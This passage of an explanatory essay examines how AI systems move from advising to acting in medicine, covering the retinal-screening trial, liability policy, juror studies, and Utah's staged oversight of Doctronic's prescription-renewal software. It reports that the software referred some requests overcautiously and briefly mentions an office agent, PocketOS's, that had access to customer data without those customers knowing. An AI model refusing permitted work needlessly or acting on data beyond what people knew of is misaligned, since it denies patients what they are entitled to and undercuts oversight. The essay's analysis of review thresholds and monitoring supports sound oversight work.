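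The evidence came from *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites in the United States and analysed results for 819. Before starting, the researchers set targets of 85% for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, and 82.5% for specificity, the share of people without it whom the system correctly clears. Expert graders at an independent centre used more detailed images to determine who had the disease.

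The system achieved a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, beating both targets. The margin of error for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could have been slightly below 85%. If 1,000 people are screened and 240 have the disease, the system would miss about 31 cases and refer about 71 healthy people unnecessarily.

This early study is now eight years old and doesn't show what medical AI can do today, but its design is still useful. The researchers fixed the required performance in advance and tested the whole procedure, including photography, in the surgeries where staff would use it. Requiring the software only to match the average doctor would have set an easier target, since eye specialists had missed many more cases in older studies the paper cites.

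The targets also suited the decision. A healthy person who gets an unnecessary referral loses an afternoon, and a person whose disease the software misses should be tested again in a year. An 87% detection rate would be alarmingly low for software that decided whether to send home a patient with chest pain.

### Who should pay for autonomous medical tools

In 2019 the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, adopted a policy that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. For autonomous systems that screen, diagnose or treat, the AMA thinks this is the developer, who should accept liability for the system's failures and carry suitable insurance. If a hospital or insurer makes doctors use a system in a way that stops them from reducing the risk, the AMA would hold that organisation liable instead.

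This policy benefits doctors, but it also resembles Calabresi's argument about the cheapest cost avoider. A family doctor using IDx-DR cannot check the software's reading, because it is designed for practices without an eye specialist. Its maker has accepted the principle and said that it carries malpractice insurance. However, the policy does not bind courts, and a doctor could still be careless in other ways, such as ignoring a referral the software recommended.

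Stricter regulation before sale can also reduce a manufacturer's liability afterwards. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks most state-law claims that a device's design was unsafe. IDx-DR went through a less demanding process, so its maker could not count on the same protection. But a developer whose autonomous software obtained the most demanding approval might be harder to sue than one whose advisory software the FDA had never examined.

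### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

When software advises a doctor, a malpractice jury may have to decide whether the doctor was right to follow the advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how people judge that decision in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor who received AI advice on a drug dose and whose patient was then harmed. The advice was either standard or unusual, and the doctor either followed or rejected it.

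When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed it more favourably than doctors who rejected it, but they did not similarly favour doctors who rejected unusual advice. They seem to have treated following the AI as reasonable in itself, whereas lawyers had expected unusual advice to be dangerous to follow.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had more than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

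| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used none | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It found the problem, and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The same, and participants learned how often its alarms were false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged the radiologist much more harshly for overruling an AI system that turned out to be right. When the radiologist made the same mistake as the AI, they were not clearly more lenient than when the radiologist used no AI. In the brain bleed case, participants who learned about false alarms did not judge the radiologist more harshly for disagreeing with the AI, presumably because they could see why a sensible radiologist might ignore an alarm.

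Both experiments used short written stories, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. American malpractice law also still relies heavily on what other doctors would have done. Neither study tested how jurors would judge a developer whose software had acted alone. Still, a doctor who expects jurors to think this way has a reason to accept recommendations she doubts, because nobody sues when she rightly rejects one. She would then catch a smaller share of the software's errors. Hospitals could reduce this pressure by recording the software's false alarm rate so that a jury can see it later.

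### Two fields compared

| | Automated driving in Great Britain | Medical software in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the stricter duties | Nobody is monitoring the vehicle, ready to step in | No professional can independently review the recommendation, or the software analyses images or signals |
| Who carries them | The authorised company, and a licensed operator if there is no user in charge | The developer, before sale; doctors and hospitals can still face malpractice claims |
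| Human benchmark | A careful and competent driver | No general one; the retinal trial set targets against expert graders |
| Who compensates the victim first | The vehicle's insurer | Whoever the patient can prove is liable |

Driving and medical rules both impose extra duties when regulators no longer expect a person to catch the machine's mistakes, not whenever a machine acts. Autopilot acts on the road but falls outside the British self-driving scheme because a driver supervises it. Software that reads a scan is an FDA device even if it only advises.

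The British driving scheme assigns responsibility more clearly than the American medical rules do. A company knows before its vehicle's first journey that it will be responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the user knows when she may stop watching. An American patient harmed by autonomous software may still have to go to court to find out whether the developer, the clinic or the doctor is responsible. The medical rules are better at setting a measurable target before release, partly because researchers can find 200 people with eye disease for a trial far more quickly than a test fleet would have 200 serious crashes.

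Driving and medical rules are both weakest where they rely on a person to check the system. Tesla could sell Autopilot without showing that drivers would stay attentive, and a developer can use the FDA exemption without showing that doctors review the software's recommendations. A regulator could ask for that evidence before granting an exemption, for example by requiring a test of whether doctors catch planted errors while working at a normal clinic pace.

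## Moving from advice to action in stages

The metformin patient could have asked a real AI system for her renewal. In January 2026 Utah let the company Doctronic start using AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, and metformin is on its list of drugs. Physicians approve every renewal at first, and the state can reduce their role as evidence accumulates.

### Utah's three phases

A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the prescription with national dispensing records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. It must refer complicated or contradictory cases to a physician, and the patient or her pharmacist can ask for a physician at any time.

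The state and Doctronic signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025. It has three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends the renewal itself and a physician reviews every one afterwards.
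- After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The software needs approval in phase one but acts on its own from phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that physicians check only 10% of cases in phase two. That would be a much weaker safeguard, because they would review about 100 of the 1,000 patients instead of all of them.

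About seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, Fierce Healthcare reported. Utah has also made that phase harder to finish by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs instead of 250 in total, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the groups match the nine classes in the original drug list, the new total is at least 2,250. The agreement's 12 months ended in October 2026, and any continuation needs a new decision from the office.

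The original list of 192 drugs excluded controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May memorandum. The last exclusion was not strict, since metformin was on the list and the same memorandum names a kidney test as relevant to it. The state later removed butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache tablets, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. For the blood thinner apixaban, the memorandum proposed questions about bleeding before every refill, current laboratory results on file and a physician visit at about day 90. It proposed nothing similar for metformin, but it did recommend that Doctronic ask patients to share their medical records or take a free telehealth appointment. If a patient declined both, nobody would see the hospital's letter.

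### What the state promised not to enforce

An AI system has no medical licence, so it would normally break Utah law by renewing prescriptions. In the agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for this as long as the company keeps to the terms. The agreement also relaxes some telehealth rules. It doesn't affect federal law, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the Food and Drug Administration as taking a hands-off approach.

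Each renewal still goes out under a licensed physician's name. The office's FAQ describes the licensing standards for these physicians as "untouched", but under the signed agreement, the division will not enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who relies on the AI. This seems fair to a physician who never saw the request, and it avoids one form of Elish's moral crumple zone. But the name on the prescription then offers less protection than a patient would assume.

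The state did not waive anyone's right to sue, so an injured patient can still bring a claim against Doctronic or the physician. The company must also cover any claims against the state agencies that arise from its work. Doctronic's terms of service had capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, and the office wanted that cap lifted for AI renewals.

### The medical board's letter

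Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April 2026 to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it began. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They promised to involve the board more, and the two sides later set up a joint working group.

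The reply addresses the danger that week reasonably well, but the board's medical objection matters most in the later phases. The pilot partly meets that objection by limiting how many refills a patient can get before seeing a clinician. Doctronic had described routine refills as lower-risk encounters that could receive lighter scrutiny. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that a renewal may require someone to notice overdue lab work or a new drug interaction. Apixaban renewals need that much attention, though antihistamine renewals seldom do.

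### Five months of results

In May the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, Fierce Healthcare reports. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The software referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, and reviewers thought 69% of those referrals were justified and the rest overcautious.

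Out of 1,000 requests, the software would recommend 720 renewals and refer the other 280. The first physician would approve about 655 of the renewals and the second another 43, leaving 22 that neither approved. Of the referrals, 87 would be unnecessary. The software therefore seems cautious on the whole, which is a good sign at this stage.

But agreement does not show that the software was right, because the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If it never obtained the metformin patient's hospital letter, a careful physician could look at her case, reach the same decision and be wrong for the same reason.

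The 97% figure is also inflated because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. If a second physician had also reviewed the approved cases and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved about 83% of the recommendations. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, notes that clinicians agreed with the software as often as with one another. This suggests that many of the disagreements were matters of opinion, but two doctors working from the same incomplete record can also make the same mistake.

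The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They may have been honest, but their employer needed good results to reach phase two. A physician who approved every case without reading it would also produce perfect agreement. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which would be most useful if the evaluators decided each case before seeing the software's answer and had access to records the software lacked.

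Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* cites a more impressive figure, a 99.2% match with physicians' treatment plans. It comes from a study by the company's scientists of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations, in which the software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time. Urgent care mostly involves choosing a treatment for a new complaint, such as a sore throat, whereas a renewal involves deciding whether a drug still suits the patient, often when she feels well and the only warning sign is in a laboratory report. A system could be excellent at the first task and still miss that sign. Bressman, a critic of the pilot quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, said Utah should have asked for data on refills before starting it.

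### What a clean trial can prove

Suppose phase one ends with 250 reviewed renewals and no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors could still be about 1.2%. At that rate, each renewal has a 98.8% chance of having no serious error, and the chance of 250 such renewals in a row is about 5%. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1.2%. For larger trials, dividing three by the number of error-free cases gives nearly the same upper limit.

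This assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice half, the limit doubles.

| Reviewed cases with no serious error found | Highest plausible error rate | If reviewers notice only half of serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.48% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

If the developer found one serious error, it would need about 4,750 cases instead of 3,000 to rule out a serious error rate of 0.1%.

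The second row shows where Doctronic would stand after a flawless phase two. That result might be enough to show that the software's error rate is below break-even for mild mistakes, but it would be weak evidence about rare, severe ones. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 puts somebody in hospital. A trial of 1,250 renewals would have an 88% chance of including no such case, and the software could then put 100 people in hospital for every million renewals.

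The state's early safety record has the same limits. About three months after the launch, nobody had reported a serious incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, and the worst rating in Doctronic's own analyses of cases where its software and a physician disagreed was "minor-to-moderate risk". This is mildly reassuring, but Doctronic has to report only the injuries it learns of, and a patient who goes to hospital with lactic acidosis may never connect it with her online refill.

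Testing on random patients is also an inefficient way to check for a known danger. If one metformin patient in 200 has a bad kidney result that the software can't access, a trial of 250 metformin renewals has a 29% chance of including no such patient. Even if it includes one or two, the software might get them right by luck. A developer could learn more by collecting 3,000 old charts of patients whose kidneys had failed and checking whether the software would have refused to renew. This test can find a dangerous gap before any patient is exposed to it, but it can't replace the live trial because it doesn't measure how often errors happen in ordinary use.

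### A threshold for each kind of action

Moving a whole system from advising to acting makes little sense when some of its actions are trivial and others are dangerous. The table gives example requirements for a clinic's software and an office agent.

| Action | Likely harm from an error | Can somebody undo it? | Before a person stops approving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an appointment | A wasted journey | Yes, with a phone call | 250 clean cases |
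| Paying a regular supplier up to $500 | A small loss | Usually | 3,000 clean cases and a daily limit |
| Renewing an antihistamine | Mild side effects | Yes, by stopping the tablets | 3,000 clean cases |
| Renewing metformin | A hospital stay | Only if someone notices in time | 30,000 clean cases, a test on charts with failing kidneys, and no renewal without a recent result |
| Paying $50,000 to a new supplier | A serious loss | Rarely | Keep the approval |
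| Deleting live customer data | Other businesses stop working | Only with a separate backup | Keep the approval |

Severity and reversibility account for most of the differences. The last two actions are also so rare that approving them all takes little time, and no office would have 30,000 cases to learn from.

PocketOS's customers did not know that an agent had access to their data, so they could not watch for mistakes or complain early. An action that affects third parties therefore needs more evidence beforehand, a way to tell them when it goes wrong, and money set aside to compensate them.

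Volume affects how much damage a fault can do before anybody finds it. Suppose a faulty update ruins 1% of the prescription renewals that software sends, and the clinic takes a week to notice. At 1,000 renewals a day, 70 patients would get the wrong drug or dose, compared with 7 if the software were limited to 100 a day. So a regulator could raise the daily limit gradually after approval ends, instead of removing it on the first day.

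The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy already varies its requirements in this way. Its FAQ says that it demands more evidence as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. For a second company, Legion Health, which renews only psychiatric drugs, the office says physicians must agree with the company's system on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's figures of 91% and 97% would both fall below those thresholds.

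*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that Utah had added three more pilots by October 2026, including one in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. The pilots could eventually lead to treatment without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). The acne software can prescribe only creams and similar products, and must turn away anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. At first, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. To move to the next stage, the software needs at least 95% agreement and must not have missed any of these exclusions in hundreds of cases. The exclusion requirement is better than the agreement requirement because facts such as a patient's age don't depend on clinical opinion.

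### Singapore and the European Union

Singapore's IMDA published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which covers agents in any industry, in January 2026. The framework advises companies to restrict an agent's tools and permissions based on how much error the task can tolerate, what the agent can access and whether its actions are reversible. It also advises them to decide in advance which steps need a person's approval, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. Companies should then test the agent, introduce it gradually, monitor it and check whether its human reviewers are effective.

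Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding but applies only to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes credit scoring, recruitment and many medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

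Utah requires a minimum number of reviewed cases and a regulator's permission before a person may stop approving each action. Singapore leaves the decision to the company, provided that it has assessed and limited the risks and kept human approval for the most serious steps. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy. This could mean watching the system and stepping in, and the article generally does not require anyone to approve each action. The main exception is identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

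Neither Singapore nor the EU sets a number, so a company can follow their rules and still not know whether 250 clean cases are enough. Utah sets numbers, but only for a few medical products. Most office agents that buy, book and send messages fall outside both Utah's pilots and Article 14, so Singapore's voluntary framework is the closest guide for them.

### When a system should go back to advising

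Permission to act should be easy to withdraw. In Utah's newer pilots for acne and physical therapy, the company must report a severe injury or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case. Doctronic's agreement has no such automatic rule, so the office has to decide whether to step in. It can demand a plan to fix a problem, and it can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

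For less serious errors, the clinic can decide in advance how many should end the software's permission to act alone. If it gave permission expecting one error in 1,000 renewals, four or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so at four a person should start approving renewals again. A single severe injury is reason enough to stop at once and investigate, because every copy of the software may be making the same mistake. The clinic can usually suspend only the action that failed, so that a metformin error doesn't delay antihistamine renewals.

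Evidence about a model may no longer apply after an update. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests after reviewers found it overcautious. That would help the 87 patients in every 1,000 whom it needlessly refers, but earlier results would not show that the more permissive version was safe. The agreement does not require the count to restart after an update.

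Starting over after every small correction would discourage developers from fixing anything. A faster method is to run 3,000 stored requests through both versions and have physicians review the cases where the answers differ. If only 40 differ, the review takes an afternoon. This comparison will not reveal mistakes that both versions make, or show how patients respond to differently worded questions, so a larger update should also go through another period of full review. The AI Act makes a similar distinction, generally requiring a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification".

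New uses need new evidence too. A good record on renewals would be weak evidence that the same software could choose a patient's first drug, just as the urgent-care study was weak evidence about renewals.

All of this requires somebody to take over when the software loses its permission to act. A clinic that has dismissed its reviewing doctors can't return to the version that only advises at short notice, and its patients would run out of tablets. The clinic should keep enough staff to make the switch, or have a contract with someone who can supply the staff.

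### What insurance adds

Utah requires companies in its pilots to carry insurance against harm from AI or show that they can pay for it themselves. Applicants must submit the policy before the state approves them, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. Doctronic's original agreement contains no insurance clause, but the company says its programme has malpractice cover. The policy should explicitly cover AI, because since January 2026 insurers in the United States have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to general liability policies.

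Insurance makes it more likely that a patient who wins her case will be paid, especially if the developer is a small company. An insurer may insist on precautions, such as a recent kidney test, before it offers cover. But a malpractice policy normally pays only when the insured party is legally liable, so the patient still has to prove her claim, unlike the cyclist hit by a self-driving car in Britain.

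Insurance policies also have limits. If a faulty update injures 20 patients at a cost of $400,000 each, the total is $8 million, and a policy that pays up to $3 million a year would leave $5 million uncovered. Self-insurance is even less reliable if the company's only product has just failed.

Insurance can be cheap because few victims claim, so a low premium doesn't prove that a system is safe. Suppose one in 10,000 renewals made by software causes a $400,000 injury. If every victim claimed, the insurer would need to charge $40 per renewal just to cover the payments. It would need only $4 if one victim in ten claimed, or if every victim claimed but the software were ten times safer. A regulator can't tell from the price which of these two explains the $4, and an insurer pricing a new product has no more data on it than the regulator does.

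### Slow trials and tired reviewers

Staged trials are slow. A pilot that took seven months to complete its first 250 renewals would take seven years to reach 3,000 at the same pace. Meanwhile, patients who can't get an appointment go without their tablets. The office's May memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with people not taking their medication as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, another of Doctronic's founders, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions.

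That is a good reason to speed up the trials, but not to accept weaker evidence. The pilot had produced no robust evidence of benefit after three months, so nobody yet knows how many of those patients it would help. Patients also get most of the convenience during phase one, since they can ask for a renewal at midnight and a physician can approve it the next morning. The reviews are cheap, since 3,000 of them at five minutes each take 250 hours, or $37,500 at $150 an hour for a physician. The trials are short of patients, so several states or clinics could pool their results if they use the same version of the software.

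The more serious objection is that reviewers may stop paying attention long before the software has proved reliable. A physician who has seen two thousand sound renewals may be clicking through them like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, and the trial will record a long run without errors because nobody was checking for them.

Spreading the work helps, since 30 physicians sharing 3,000 reviews over 20 working days would each have only five a day. The trial's organisers can also plant 40 requests with known errors, which the system blocks from reaching a pharmacy. If the physicians refuse only 20, they have missed half the planted errors, and the developer needs about 6,000 clean cases to rule out an error rate of 0.1%.
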